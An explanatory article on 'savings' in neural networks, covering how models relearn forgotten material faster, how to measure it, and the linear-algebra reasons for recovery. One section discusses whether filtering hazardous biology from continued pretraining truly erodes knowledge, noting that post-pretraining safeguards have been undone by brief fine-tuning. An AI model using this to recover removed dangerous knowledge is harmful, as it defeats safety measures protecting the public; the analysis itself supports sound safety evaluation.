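# Relearning savings: how neural networks quickly recover knowledge they forgot through disuse

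## Forgetting, disuse and savings

When a neural network learns one body of material and then trains for a long time on something else, it often stops giving correct answers about the first. For example, a language model that can write both English and French might write only English after enough training on English alone. Testing its answers cannot determine whether the French is gone, because a network may fail to produce an answer while still having most of what it would need to produce one. Another way to find out is to teach the model French again and measure how much training that takes. Savings is the reduction in training compared with learning the material for the first time.

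Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, tested for savings in speech recognition. They trained networks on German recordings, then switched them abruptly to French, and accuracy on German fell to 25.9%. Scrambled input gave 25.4%, so by that measure no German was left. When retrained on German, these networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer training steps than networks that had previously learned only French. Some of the German had survived, though evidently not much.

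### Ebbinghaus and the savings ratio

The method comes from research on human memory. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus considered a poem that a person learns by heart, leaves alone for half a year, and then can't recall with any effort. Relearning the poem takes noticeably less time than learning it did at first, and less than learning a new poem of the same length. Relearning time therefore gives a way to compare two poems that the person can no longer recall, which a test of recall can't do because it only registers success or failure.

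For his main experiments Ebbinghaus used series of nonsense syllables instead of poems, and he was his own only subject. In a typical test he learned eight series of thirteen syllables, going on with each until he could recite it twice without a mistake. After a break of somewhere between twenty minutes and 31 days he learned the same series again to the same standard. He then divided the time saved by the original time:

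savings = (first learning cost − relearning cost) ÷ first learning cost

Learning and relearning can be measured in seconds, repetitions or, for a network, training steps. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give the example of a list that takes 25 repetitions to learn and, a day later, 20 to relearn. The saving is 5 out of 25, or 20%. Savings are zero if relearning takes all 25 repetitions and 100% if the learner still knows the list perfectly.

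In one test, Ebbinghaus took 1,156 seconds to learn the material and 467 seconds to relearn it about nineteen minutes later, a saving of 689 seconds. He divided this by 1,071 seconds, the original learning time minus 85 seconds of pure recitation, to get savings of 64%. His average savings were 58.2% after twenty minutes, 44.2% after an hour, 33.7% after a day and 21.1% after 31 days. Most of the loss came early, and what remained after a day faded slowly. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment, with Dros spending about 70 hours on syllable lists, and got a similar curve.

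Ebbinghaus strictly applied the same standard of mastery both times, since stopping early could otherwise account for part of the difference. His comparison with a new poem is also important, especially for networks, because a broadly trained network learns many new things with less training than a blank one. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found that models which had never trained on a given skill acquired it with a small fraction of the data that a model starting from nothing needed. Fast learning alone therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the material before. A claim of savings needs a control model that never learned the material but is otherwise as similar as possible to the model that forgot it.

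### How a language model trains

A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and these weights store what the network has learned. To train the network, a program runs examples through it and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The program then works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, and changes all the weights slightly in those directions. This update is called a gradient step, and the learning rate sets its size.

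In pretraining, a developer runs this procedure over a broad collection of text. This is the first stage and usually by far the longest. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material, to adapt the model to a task or a style of answering.

Continued pretraining means resuming next-token training of a finished model on another large body of text. It works the same way as fine-tuning on plain text, but uses more text, on a broader range of subjects. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) compares two such runs on models with seven billion weights. One run used 100 billion tokens from a general Portuguese corpus. The other used only the educational and scientific part of that corpus and a fifth of the computation, but its model's overall benchmark score was about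 two points higher.

A filtered corpus is a text collection with documents or passages on a chosen subject removed. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models without biological knowledge that could help in making weapons. Their filter first checked each document against a list of keywords and kept any with fewer than two matches, which was over 90% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier, a network that sorts texts into categories, could then pick out which of the remaining documents were really about the subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining collection. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

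### Catastrophic forgetting

A gradient step lowers the loss on the current examples without taking earlier ones into account. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration of the resulting forgetting in 1989, with a small network that first learned the seventeen sums that involve adding one and then the seventeen that involve adding two. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network's score on the adding-one sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of practice on the adding-two sums, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. Researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting.

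French attributes this forgetting to the network's use of one shared set of weights for every fact. When a network knows the ones, its weights have a particular setting, a point in what he calls weight space. Learning the twos moves it to another point, which may be useless for the ones even if it is nearby. Weight space seems to have cliffs, where even a small move ruins earlier learning. But after a small move, the way back may also be short, which leaves some hope for relearning.

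Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, argued that a network's weights could still encode information about the ones addition facts however poorly it scored on them, and they tested this with Ebbinghaus's savings measure. French notes that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned very quickly, but that later work found deeper forgetting.

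### Disuse, the passage of time and unlearning

Disuse in a neural network is the absence of some material from training while the network goes on learning other material. It is more natural to measure it in gradient steps or tokens than in elapsed time, because a network's weights do not change with time alone. A model stored on a disk for a year would show savings of 100% on everything it knew. Ebbinghaus wrote that ideas "left to themselves" gradually fade, but his intervals were not empty either, and he described his question as the effect of time or of the daily events that fill it.

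During disuse, training on new material moves the shared weights, as the twos did in the arithmetic network. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which acts only while training is running and shrinks every weight by a tiny proportion at each step. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ in addition to the usual nudge, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. With the ordinary values η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, a weight that no example pushes back up falls to about 37% of its size over 100,000 steps. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that strong enough weight decay makes a model lose unused knowledge sooner.

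Unlearning, unlike disuse, is training intended to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a finished model, and it commonly uses examples of what it is meant to remove. Circuit breaking, one of the methods that O'Brien and colleagues tested, takes texts on the unwanted subject and alters the model until its internal activity on them points in a direction unrelated to the original one. A second term in the training objective keeps the activity on harmless texts as it was. In disuse, the training data has no examples of the missing subject, and no term in the loss penalises knowledge of it.

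A behaviour can still vanish quickly. Luo and colleagues pretrained a model on English and French, then continued with English alone, and the model soon stopped writing French even though nothing directly penalised French. This is partly because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so a training step that makes an English word more likely at the start of a passage makes the French alternatives less likely.

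That push depends on the training text still having places where the missing material could have come next. English-only text has one at the start of every passage, where another language could have begun. A corpus without virology has few places where a fact about viruses could have come next, so the direct push against such facts is probably weaker, and more of the forgetting will be a by-product of learning other things.

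### Suppression and erosion

A model that has stopped writing French may have undergone either suppression or erosion. Suppression is the loss of a behaviour while the internal information that supports it survives, and erosion is the gradual loss of that information. The information is in the network's representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode its inputs. Under suppression, the model still encodes the meaning of a French sentence and can use it to predict an English continuation. As erosion proceeds, the encoding of a real French sentence becomes more like the encoding of the same tokens in random order.

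The bilingual model of Luo and colleagues suppressed French before it began to lose it. During English-only training, its French output collapsed well within the first hundred steps, while its encoding of French began to deteriorate only after about a hundred. When French returned to the training data before that point, the model recovered it at once. After that point, it relearned French much less well. Testing only the model's French output would not have distinguished the two stages, because the output failed in both.

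A single network can also show some of both. In the speech networks of Plantinga and colleagues, the trace of German was almost entirely in the lowest four of twelve layers, which process sound before it becomes recognisable speech units. A saving of 14% is about what one might expect if the networks had lost most of their German but kept some of this early sound processing.

Relearning distinguishes suppressed knowledge from eroded knowledge better than a test of answers does. A recovery curve plots performance on the forgotten material against the amount of retraining. The curve should rise sharply within a few steps if the knowledge was only suppressed, but no faster than a control model's curve if the knowledge has fully eroded.

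### Continuing a released model on filtered text

This matters in practice to anyone who wants a model without some piece of knowledge but cannot afford to build one. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models from scratch on filtered text, so the models were exposed to little of the relevant material. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage they quote, describes models of this kind as "prohibitively expensive for most actors to develop independently". The cheaper option is to continue pretraining an open-weight model on a filtered corpus. The education-only run in *Curió-Edu 7B* needed about 20 billion tokens, less than a twenty-fifth of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used for a model of nearly the same size.

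A released model that is further pretrained on filtered text might fail the same test as a model trained on filtered text from the start, but for a different reason. The released model may well have learned the subject already, and continued pretraining only puts that knowledge into disuse. If disuse suppresses the knowledge, anyone who has the new weights can probably recover it with a short round of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that people have undone other safeguards added after pretraining in several hundred steps or fewer, while their own models, trained on filtered text from the start, resisted for up to 10,000 steps. If disuse erodes the knowledge far enough, the released model could become almost as resistant as one trained on filtered text from the start.

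Some people who train a model on a narrower corpus don't want it to lose its other knowledge. For example, a group that continues training a model on educational text alone may later want it to write about football again. They would much rather the training had suppressed the model's knowledge of football than eroded it.

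## Measuring savings in a neural network

A savings experiment on a network has four steps. The experimenter trains the network on some material until it reaches a set standard, then trains it on other things until it does badly on a test of the original material. Next, the experimenter retrains the network on the original material, testing it regularly to trace a recovery curve. Finally, the experimenter repeats the retraining procedure with material the network never learned, or with another network that never learned the original material.

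### The addition network

French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, credit Hetherington and Seidenberg with the first use of the savings measure on a neural network. In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt McCloskey and Cohen's addition network and trained it on sixteen adding-one sums for 40 epochs, or passes through the whole set. Its score on these sums collapsed once it began training on the adding-two sums, as the original network's had.

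After training the network on the twos for 40 epochs, they retrained it on a mixture of the ones and the adding-three sums, which were new to it. Over the first 25 epochs it made significantly fewer errors on the ones, whereas it should have learned both sets at the same rate if the twos had wiped out the ones completely. To check whether the ones were simply easier, they also trained networks on the mixture from the start, and found no significant difference between the two sets.

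The network's accuracy on the ones recovered from 12.5% to 86.3% in three epochs and to 97.5% in five. This early recovery is the weakest evidence of savings, because over the same five epochs the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never seen before. Most of the early gain probably came from things that help with any addition problem, such as a good internal code for the digits. The advantage of the ones only appeared over a longer stretch of training.

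Even so, the result qualified the early reports of catastrophic forgetting, since a network that scored near zero might still have kept some of what it had learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg argued that the collapse depended on training in strict blocks, with no practice on the ones after the twos began. In another simulation, they gradually introduced new sums while phasing out the old. Thirty-five epochs after its last practice on the ones, that network still got 91% of them right. They also warned that a few small simulations couldn't settle how serious the problem was in general.

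Savings soon became a common measure. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, the summary of a 1993 workshop, records that every author there used it. Retraining changes the network, so testing one item can affect the result for the next. To avoid this, French and Chater taught a network the voting records of twenty members of Congress one after another, saved its weights, and restored them before relearning each record. An ordinary network needed an average of 30.8 epochs to relearn a record, while one trained with their method for protecting earlier learning needed 16.9.

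### Relearning the same tasks many times

*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (Davidson and Mozer, 2019) followed relearning over many rounds. The network answered yes-or-no questions about images of coloured, textured shapes, such as whether an image contained a red object. Training ran in ten episodes, each adding one question, so the network learned the first question in one episode and relearned it in the other nine. Half the training examples were for the new question, and the other half were split equally among the old ones. An episode ended when the network reached 95% accuracy on every question so far.

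The number of examples the network needed to get back to 95% accuracy on an old question fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of times it had trained on the question cut the examples needed by about the same proportion. By the last few episodes, the network had almost stopped forgetting the first question. Davidson and Mozer also copied the network at the start of each episode and trained the copy on only the new question. The more often the network had practised an old question, the more slowly the copy's accuracy on it decayed.

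In the one exception, relearning the first question in the second episode took more examples than learning it originally, so the savings were negative. This interference nearly vanished when the first two questions were about different properties, such as colour and then shape.

These curves compare a network's relearning of a question with its first attempt at it, much as Ebbinghaus compared his own relearning with his original learning. But the network was also getting better at learning in general. From the third question on, each new one took fewer examples than the one before. Some of the fall in retraining effort must therefore come from better image processing rather than memory of a particular question. Sequences that mixed colour, shape and texture gave much the same results as sequences about a single property, and Davidson and Mozer conclude that tasks affected one another mainly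 because the network was learning to process images.

### Separating memory from general skill

A control model can separate the savings due to earlier training on the lost material from those due to other training. Suppose a fresh model needs 200 updates (gradient steps) to learn a set of facts about an imaginary town. A lapsed model, which learned those facts and then trained for a long time without them, needs 120 updates to relearn them. Its total saving is 80 updates out of 200, or 40%. A matched control, which had all the same training except on the facts, needs 150 updates. It saves 50 updates, or 25%, perhaps because its training covered the town's street names and the style of the questions. Only the lapsed model's other 30 updates of savings, or 15 percentage points, are specific to the lost facts.

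| Invented model | Updates needed | Saving compared with the fresh model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 200 | – |
| Matched control | 150 | 25% |
| Lapsed | 120 | 40% |

The percentage saved also depends on the denominator. Thirty updates is 15% of what the fresh model needed but 20% of what the control needed. Some researchers who study unlearning compare the model directly with one that never saw the data. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a score based on such a comparison, the Anamnesis Index, which is near 1 if little information is left and well below 1 if some remains. If the index were a simple ratio of relearning times, it would be 120 ÷ 150, or 0.8, for the lapsed model.

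The savings measurement is accurate only if the control matches the network being tested in everything except having learned the facts. If the control had never seen the street names, it might need 170 updates, and the experimenter would mistake familiarity with the names for memory of the facts. If it had accidentally learned a few of the facts, it might need only 130, and the experimenter would underestimate the savings.

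Hetherington and Seidenberg avoided having to match two networks by training one network on two sets of sums. Training on either set then started from the same weights, but the comparison was fair only if the sets were equally hard, so they had to check that too. If the control is a second network, the material can be the same, but the experimenter has to match everything else in the two training histories.

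### Three ways to score a recovery curve

Counting the training steps a model needs to reach a chosen performance threshold is closest to Ebbinghaus's own method. In the speech experiment, Plantinga and colleagues tested their networks every 100 steps and drew a straight line between the two nearest tests to estimate when each network reached the threshold. The result is easy to understand, but it depends on an arbitrary threshold and doesn't describe the rest of the learning curve.

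Early gain is the amount by which performance rises over the first few updates. For a language model, a convenient scale is the log-odds of the right answer:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds of the right answer are ln(p/(1 − p)), measured in nats, where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2 and 99% has about 4.6. The experimenter subtracts each model's starting log-odds from its later log-odds and averages the gains. Savings are the lapsed model's average gain minus the control's.

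The area between two recovery curves takes in a longer stretch of training. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, define a normalised version:

transfer = (A − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

A is the network's average success rate over the training period, and A₀ is the same average for a network that learns the task from scratch. A savings value of 1 means perfect performance throughout, 0 means no advantage over learning from scratch, and a negative value means that earlier training slowed learning. *CLEVA-Compass* (2021) describes a related measure, the area under only the early part of a learning curve.

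#### Ceilings

None of these measures works well when the lapsed model still knows most of the material. A model that starts above the threshold needs no updates, so its savings are 100% whether it is barely above the threshold or perfect. The area formula divides by zero if the reference network succeeds from the start.

Early gain can be even more misleading. A model that already gives the right answer a probability near 1 has almost no loss left to reduce, while a control that hasn't learned the answer can improve a lot. The calculation can then give large negative savings even though the model has forgotten nothing.

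#### Unequal starting levels

Suppose two models learn at the same rate, each gaining 0.5 nats per update, but one starts at log-odds of −1 and the other at −3. They need about 6.4 and 10.4 updates to reach a probability of 90%. Early gain correctly gives a difference of zero, but steps to threshold gives the first model a saving of 38%, and the area between the curves also favours it.

The first model's head start is real knowledge, though a test before retraining would have detected it. Subtracting each model's starting level removes the head start, but the comparison may still be unfair, because a nat may be easier to gain from some starting points than from others.

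#### Learning rate and optimizer state

A high learning rate compresses every recovery curve, so both models may cross the threshold between the same two tests. The measured difference between them then depends heavily on how the experimenter interpolates. The learning rate also changes how much of the recovery falls inside the window for early gain. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their area measure depends on the settings of the learning algorithm.

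Many training runs also begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs gradually from near zero. Plantinga and colleagues shortened theirs to 1,000 steps for relearning. If a warm-up added 50 updates to each model in the invented example, the counts would be 250, 200 and 170. The specific saving would drop from 15 to 12 percentage points, although the models' memory had not changed. The warm-up could affect early gain more, since it covers the updates that early gain averages, and the area between the curves would also change.

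The optimizer is the part of the training program that uses gradients to update the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of recent gradients and their squares, and uses them to scale each weight's update. If a lapsed model kept the averages from its previous training, its updates would differ from those of a control with a new optimizer, even if the two models had identical weights. That difference would look like savings, or negative savings, on all three measures. The simplest remedy is to start every relearning run with a new optimizer and the same learning rate schedule.

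### Savings for single facts in a language model

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) applied these precautions to Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight language model with about 1.5 billion weights. The experiment used 576 invented facts, built from six relations with eight possible answers each. Zhou had discarded the 12.6% of candidate facts whose answers the model already ranked first.

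One of the facts was that the element of something called Myrorak is zoridium. Zhou gave the model one of three training histories for each fact:

- **Learned:** the model trained on the correct statement.
- **Control:** the model read about Myrorak's registry code, and separately that the element of something else was zoridium. It met both names but never the link between them.
- **Wrong:** the model learned that Myrorak's element was queltrium, another of the eight possible answers.

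Zhou changed which facts had which history from run to run, so no history got the easier facts. All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without repeating the old ones. Zhou used 384 of the old facts to settle the details of the method and kept the other 192 for the final test. For relearning, each fact had its own run, with a new optimizer, a constant learning rate and two sentences stating the fact. The test questions used different wording.

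The main measure was early gain, averaged over the values after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. After 100 steps of the stream, the Learned facts gained on average 0.177 nats more than the Control facts, so their odds of a right answer grew by a factor about 1.19 times as large. The differences for the three random seeds were 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats, and each 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The gap in probability between the Learned and Control facts was widest after about two updates and had nearly closed by the sixteenth.

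The Wrong history tested whether the Learned facts came back faster only because the model had practised answering a question about Myrorak's element, whatever the answer. The Wrong facts had the same practice, but they gained no more than the Control facts (mean difference −0.002 nats). This isn't quite conclusive, because interference from the competing answer might have offset a benefit from the practice. In these runs, the Learned facts again gained more than the Control facts, by a similar mean of 0.170 nats, although one of the three confidence intervals included zero.

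#### Converting the gain to updates

Zhou also trained the models on 192 fresh facts that had never appeared in their earlier training in any form. Half of these facts reached a probability of 90% within 3.7 to 4.0 updates. Zhou estimated this median with a method from medical survival studies that also counts facts that hadn't reached 90% when the run ended at 64 updates. Learned facts reached 90% about 0.69 updates sooner than Control facts, a saving of about 18% of the updates needed to learn a fresh fact.

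That 18% corresponds to the 15 percentage points in the invented example, because it excludes any savings the Control history also produced. It is less certain than the result in nats because the saving is less than one update, it was estimated by interpolating between widely spaced tests, and the confidence interval for one of the three seeds included zero.

#### Why the forgetting was only partial

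Before retraining began, the model still favoured the right answer more for Learned facts than for Control facts, by about 0.38 to 0.43 nats. This gap is more than twice as large as the savings. Zhou searched for a point where it would disappear but didn't find a usable one. The gap shrank until between 75 and 125 steps into the stream, then widened again, even though the old facts never reappeared. Overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate cut the gap to 0.09 nats, but by then the model answered at chance for both histories and could hardly predict its own training text.

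If facts that begin higher also rise faster, the head start might have produced the savings. To check this, Zhou fitted a line relating each fact's savings to its remaining head start and used it to estimate the savings at a head start of zero. The savings were still positive in every fit, and for two of the three seeds they were larger than before the adjustment. A second method used smoothed curves to compare Learned and Control facts that started from the same level. It gave savings of 0.222 to 0.264 nats.

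The adjustments make it unlikely that the measured head start explains the result. But they can't correct for a difference that the tests before retraining missed, and if few facts had a head start of zero, the fitted line may be extrapolated there.

The timing of the savings also counts against that explanation. Savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats at every checkpoint from 50 to 250 steps, while the head start shrank and grew again. The amount of visible forgetting there poorly predicted how much faster the network would relearn the fact. Earlier in the stream, savings were −4.89 nats at the start and −2.72 after 25 steps, because the Learned facts were near the ceiling and had very little left to gain.

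Zhou originally planned to compare the histories only once the models' outputs were almost identical, within 0.03 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. But two models with the same history and different random seeds were already about 0.040 apart, so no pair of models was likely to pass, however well matched. Anyone who wants a control that behaves the same as the lapsed model should first measure how much two runs of the same experiment differ.

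This is good evidence that a model can keep something specific to a single fact after much of the visible advantage has gone. However, the evidence comes from one small model, three seeds and invented facts that take only about four updates to teach, so the size of the saving may be different for knowledge from ordinary pretraining.

### Loss of plasticity

A network may also relearn slowly because it has become slow at learning anything. This problem is called loss of plasticity, and it is different from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it by training networks on a long series of image tasks, each of which was to tell apart two new categories, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has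 no hidden layers, and at some learning rates they did worse. The tasks hadn't become harder, so the networks must have become worse at learning.

In related experiments, many units had almost stopped responding to any input. Keeping the weights small reduced the problem in many cases, while the Adam optimizer made it worse.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found a milder form in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that encodes the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens of each language per turn. After every full cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured the area under its loss curve. They reset the optimizer for each language, so any slowdown had to come from the weights.

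In the larger models, practice on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, but every model eventually learned it more slowly. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million weights after the seventh. If these results extrapolate, the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the decline doesn't require abrupt switches between languages.

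Loss of plasticity seems to be worse when the training data changes abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found much less of it when the data changed gradually. Switching to a filtered corpus may be a fairly gentle change, because most of the text is similar to what came before. But earlier training also matters, since *FIRE* (2026) reports that plasticity loss in continued pretraining of language models was worse after a longer initial run.

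Loss of plasticity can hide savings completely. Suppose the lapsed model in the invented example needed 25% more updates to learn anything, while the control, which had trained less, did not. The lapsed model would then need 150 updates instead of 120, the same number as the control. The specific saving would appear to be zero even though the old knowledge was still helping.

Something similar may have happened in *Continual World*, where a network learned ten robot tasks in sequence and then the same ten again. With plain fine-tuning, average transfer fell from 0.32 on the first pass to 0.08 on the second, even though the network had already trained on every task. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as one possible reason. The training procedure may also have contributed, because at each change of task the program deleted its stored experience and began collecting more, usually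 with random movements. Keeping the old experience improved transfer from a task to itself.

The best control has had as much later training as the lapsed model. Zhou's models had three different histories but all trained on the same stream of new facts, and Hetherington and Seidenberg measured the ones and threes in the same network at the same time. If no such control exists, the experimenter can teach the lapsed model and the model it is compared with unrelated material that is new to both. If the lapsed model takes 25% longer to learn that material, learning the old material as fast as the other model is a sign of savings.

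## Why relearning some memories restores others

Retraining a network on part of what it has forgotten can bring back the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski reported this in 1986, in *Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines*. They taught a network to match twenty written words with meanings, damaged it by adding random noise to its weights, and retrained it on most of the words. The network also got better at the words they had left out, even though the meanings were arbitrary, so one word's meaning gave no clue to another's.

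In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Hinton and Plaut found the same effect when the damage came from new learning. Their network had ten input units, 100 hidden units and ten output units. After 1,300 sweeps through a set of 100 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings, it had learned every pair. They then trained it on five new pairs for 400 sweeps, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the error on the other 50 fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained 50. This held even when they retrained the network on only ten of the original pairs.

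Hinton and Plaut's explanation is that every weight helps to store many pairs. Learning the new pairs pushes the weights away from their old values, and practising some of the old pairs pushes them part of the way back, which helps the unpractised ones too. It isn't obvious that this should work, because many settings of the weights suit any one pair, and practising that pair might easily move the weights towards a setting that makes another pair worse.

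### The effect in a linear network

The simplest case is a network with no hidden layer and one output, which it computes by multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. In vector notation the output is w·x, where w is the list of weights and x the list of inputs. Suppose the weights w\* give the right output for every item in two sets, A1 and A2. Forgetting then moves the weights by some displacement d. For any item the network learned, the output is now wrong by

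error = (w\* + d)·x − w\*·x = d·x

We then retrain the network on A2 alone. Each gradient step changes the weights by some combination of A2's inputs, so training can only move the weights within the span of those inputs, which is the set of all such combinations. Training stops when the network gets every item in A2 right. By then it has removed p, the part of d that lies in the span. The remaining part, q, is perpendicular to every input in A2, so training on A2 doesn't change it.

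For an item in A1 with input x, the squared error was (p·x + q·x)² before the retraining and is (q·x)² afterwards. The improvement is therefore

improvement = (p·x)² + 2(p·x)(q·x)

Only the second term can be negative, and when it is negative enough, retraining on A2 increases the error on the A1 item. But if d is equally likely to point in any direction, then for a given q the displacement is as likely to contain −p as p, so the second term averages to zero and the error on A1 falls by (p·x)² on average. The average error stays the same only if x is perpendicular to all of A2's inputs, because p·x is then zero.

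#### Two weights

If two inputs of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, their dot product is the cosine of 60 degrees, or 0.5. Training on the second input therefore shifts the output for the first by half as much as it shifts the output for the second. If the errors on the two items are e₁ and e₂, fully relearning the second item changes the error on the first from e₁ to e₁ − e₂/2.

Whether correcting the second output helps the first depends on the signs of their errors. If d has length 1 and points midway between the two inputs, both outputs are too high by about 0.87, and correcting the second reduces the first's error to about 0.43. If d is perpendicular to that direction, one output is 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low, and correcting the second increases the first's error to 0.75.

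| Direction of d | Squared error on item 1 before | After relearning item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Midway between the inputs | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Perpendicular to that | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Averaging over these two perpendicular directions gives the same result as averaging over the whole circle. So for a random displacement, relearning one item cuts the expected squared error on the other by 25%, which is the square of the cosine. The reduction would be zero at 90 degrees and 75% at 30 degrees.

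The helpful cases outweigh the harmful ones because the inputs overlap. A random change to the weights tends to push the outputs for similar inputs the same way, so correcting one usually corrects the other. This benefit is far from guaranteed in so small a network. With inputs 60 degrees apart, the first small step of retraining on one item improves the other for 67% of possible weight displacements, but complete relearning improves it for only about 59%. Hinton and Plaut explain this decline geometrically. As training corrects the errors on the practised item, there are fewer positions in weight space from which further practice helps the other item.

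Much the same reasoning applies to a network with hidden layers, as long as the displacement is small. The direction in weight space that changes the item's output fastest then takes the place of x. Relearning one fact can help restore another if their directions overlap, even if the facts are unrelated in meaning.

### How much comes back

Practising one item may improve another only slightly, but the improvements from many items add up. Hinton and Plaut calculated the expected effect at the start of retraining for a linear network whose inputs are random zeros and ones. Two such inputs are typically about 60 degrees apart, because neither has any negative values. Practising one input-output pair therefore improves another by an expected 0.25 times as much as practising it directly. If the network practises 50 pairs, each gets 1 unit of improvement from its own practice and 0.25 from each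 of the other 49, making 13.25. A pair left out gets 0.25 from each of the 50, making 12.5. The unpractised pair thus improves 0.94 times as much as a practised one, a ratio that agreed well with simulations without hidden units. By the same formula, practising only ten pairs gives a ratio of 0.77.

The result is very different if the inputs are as often negative as positive. In a large network, two random input patterns are then almost perpendicular, and the expected transfer between two items is inversely proportional to the number of input units. A re-creation in code, cybertronai's *Fast weights with rehearsal*, used a linear network with 50 input units, each set to +1 or −1. The network learned twenty pairs, then twenty new ones, and then practised five of the original twenty. Over 30 runs, the share of digits it got right rose by an average of 22 percentage points for the five practised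 pairs and 0.9 for the other fifteen. The small overlap between input patterns of +1 and −1 is the more likely reason for the weak transfer. cybertronai attributes it to the lack of shared structure between the random pairs, but Hinton and Plaut's pairs were random too.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved a more general result. Their network is linear and has n weights. It learns n₁ items in A1 and n₂ in A2, with no more items in total than weights, and its inputs are equally likely to point in any direction. Forgetting adds random noise that also has no preferred direction and doesn't depend on the items. The network then relearns A2 completely. Under these conditions, the share of the squared error on A1 that disappears is on average

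expected improvement = n₂ ÷ n

This is because A2's inputs span n₂ of the n dimensions of weight space, and a random input has on average n₂/n of its squared length in that part of the space. Relearning half as many items as there are weights should therefore remove half the error on the rest. Stone and Jupp simulated this 1,000 times with two weights and 1,000 times with 100 weights, and the mean improvement was about 0.5 in both cases.

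Individual runs varied much more with two weights. Averaged over random inputs, relearning one item helped the other with probability 0.68. Stone and Jupp proved that this probability is always more than a half, and that it approaches 1 as the network grows, if n₁ and n₂ grow in proportion.

The effect is weaker in networks with spare weights. Relearning 90 out of 100 items removes an expected 90% of the error on the other ten in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000, because most of the random displacement lies in directions that relearning the 90 items doesn't correct. The directions that matter for pieces of text aren't random, though, and facts that share a language, a format or a subject probably overlap a great deal. Without some measure of that overlap, the formula predicts almost no recovery in a language model with billions of weights, which isn't a useful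 prediction.

Stone and Jupp also distinguish the effect from ordinary generalisation. If A1 and A2 follow the same rule, practice on A2 will improve A1 in any network, even one that never learned either set. Their proof covers items that share no such rule, where a gain on A1 depends on the network having learned it before. Both effects could occur at once in a language model, so an experimenter who sees held-out facts improve has to compare the gain with that in a control model.

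Real networks also vary in how widely they spread a memory across their weights. Hinton and Plaut warn that, with enough training, a network tends to use separate sets of units for unrelated items, which would reduce the overlap between memories. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut retrained a damaged network that mapped written words to meanings. He found that both the amount of relearning and its spread to words left out of the retraining varied considerably.

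### Training on something unrelated

A network may recover old material without practicing any of it. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that a network that had partly forgotten one task often got better at it when they started training it on something new. The title comes from their joke that someone who has forgotten a lot of French before an exam might benefit from a short unicycle ride, if the brain used the same connections for both. Language models also sometimes recover deliberately unlearned material when they are trained on other text.

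Their explanation is geometric. The weights that solve the old task can be pictured as the centre of a sphere, and forgetting has moved the network to a point on the surface. Training on a new task then moves the network towards weights that solve that task. These weights are no more likely to be on the network's side of the sphere than on the opposite side, so moving towards them usually brings the network closer to the old solution at first. On a straight path, the network would pass through the inside of the sphere before going elsewhere.

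Initial recovery becomes more likely as the number of weights increases. Suppose the new solution is 1.41 times as far from the old one as the network has strayed. A straight path to the new solution misses the inside of the sphere from 25% of starting points with two weights and about 15% with three, and the proportion approaches zero as more weights are added. So in a large network, some initial recovery should be almost certain.

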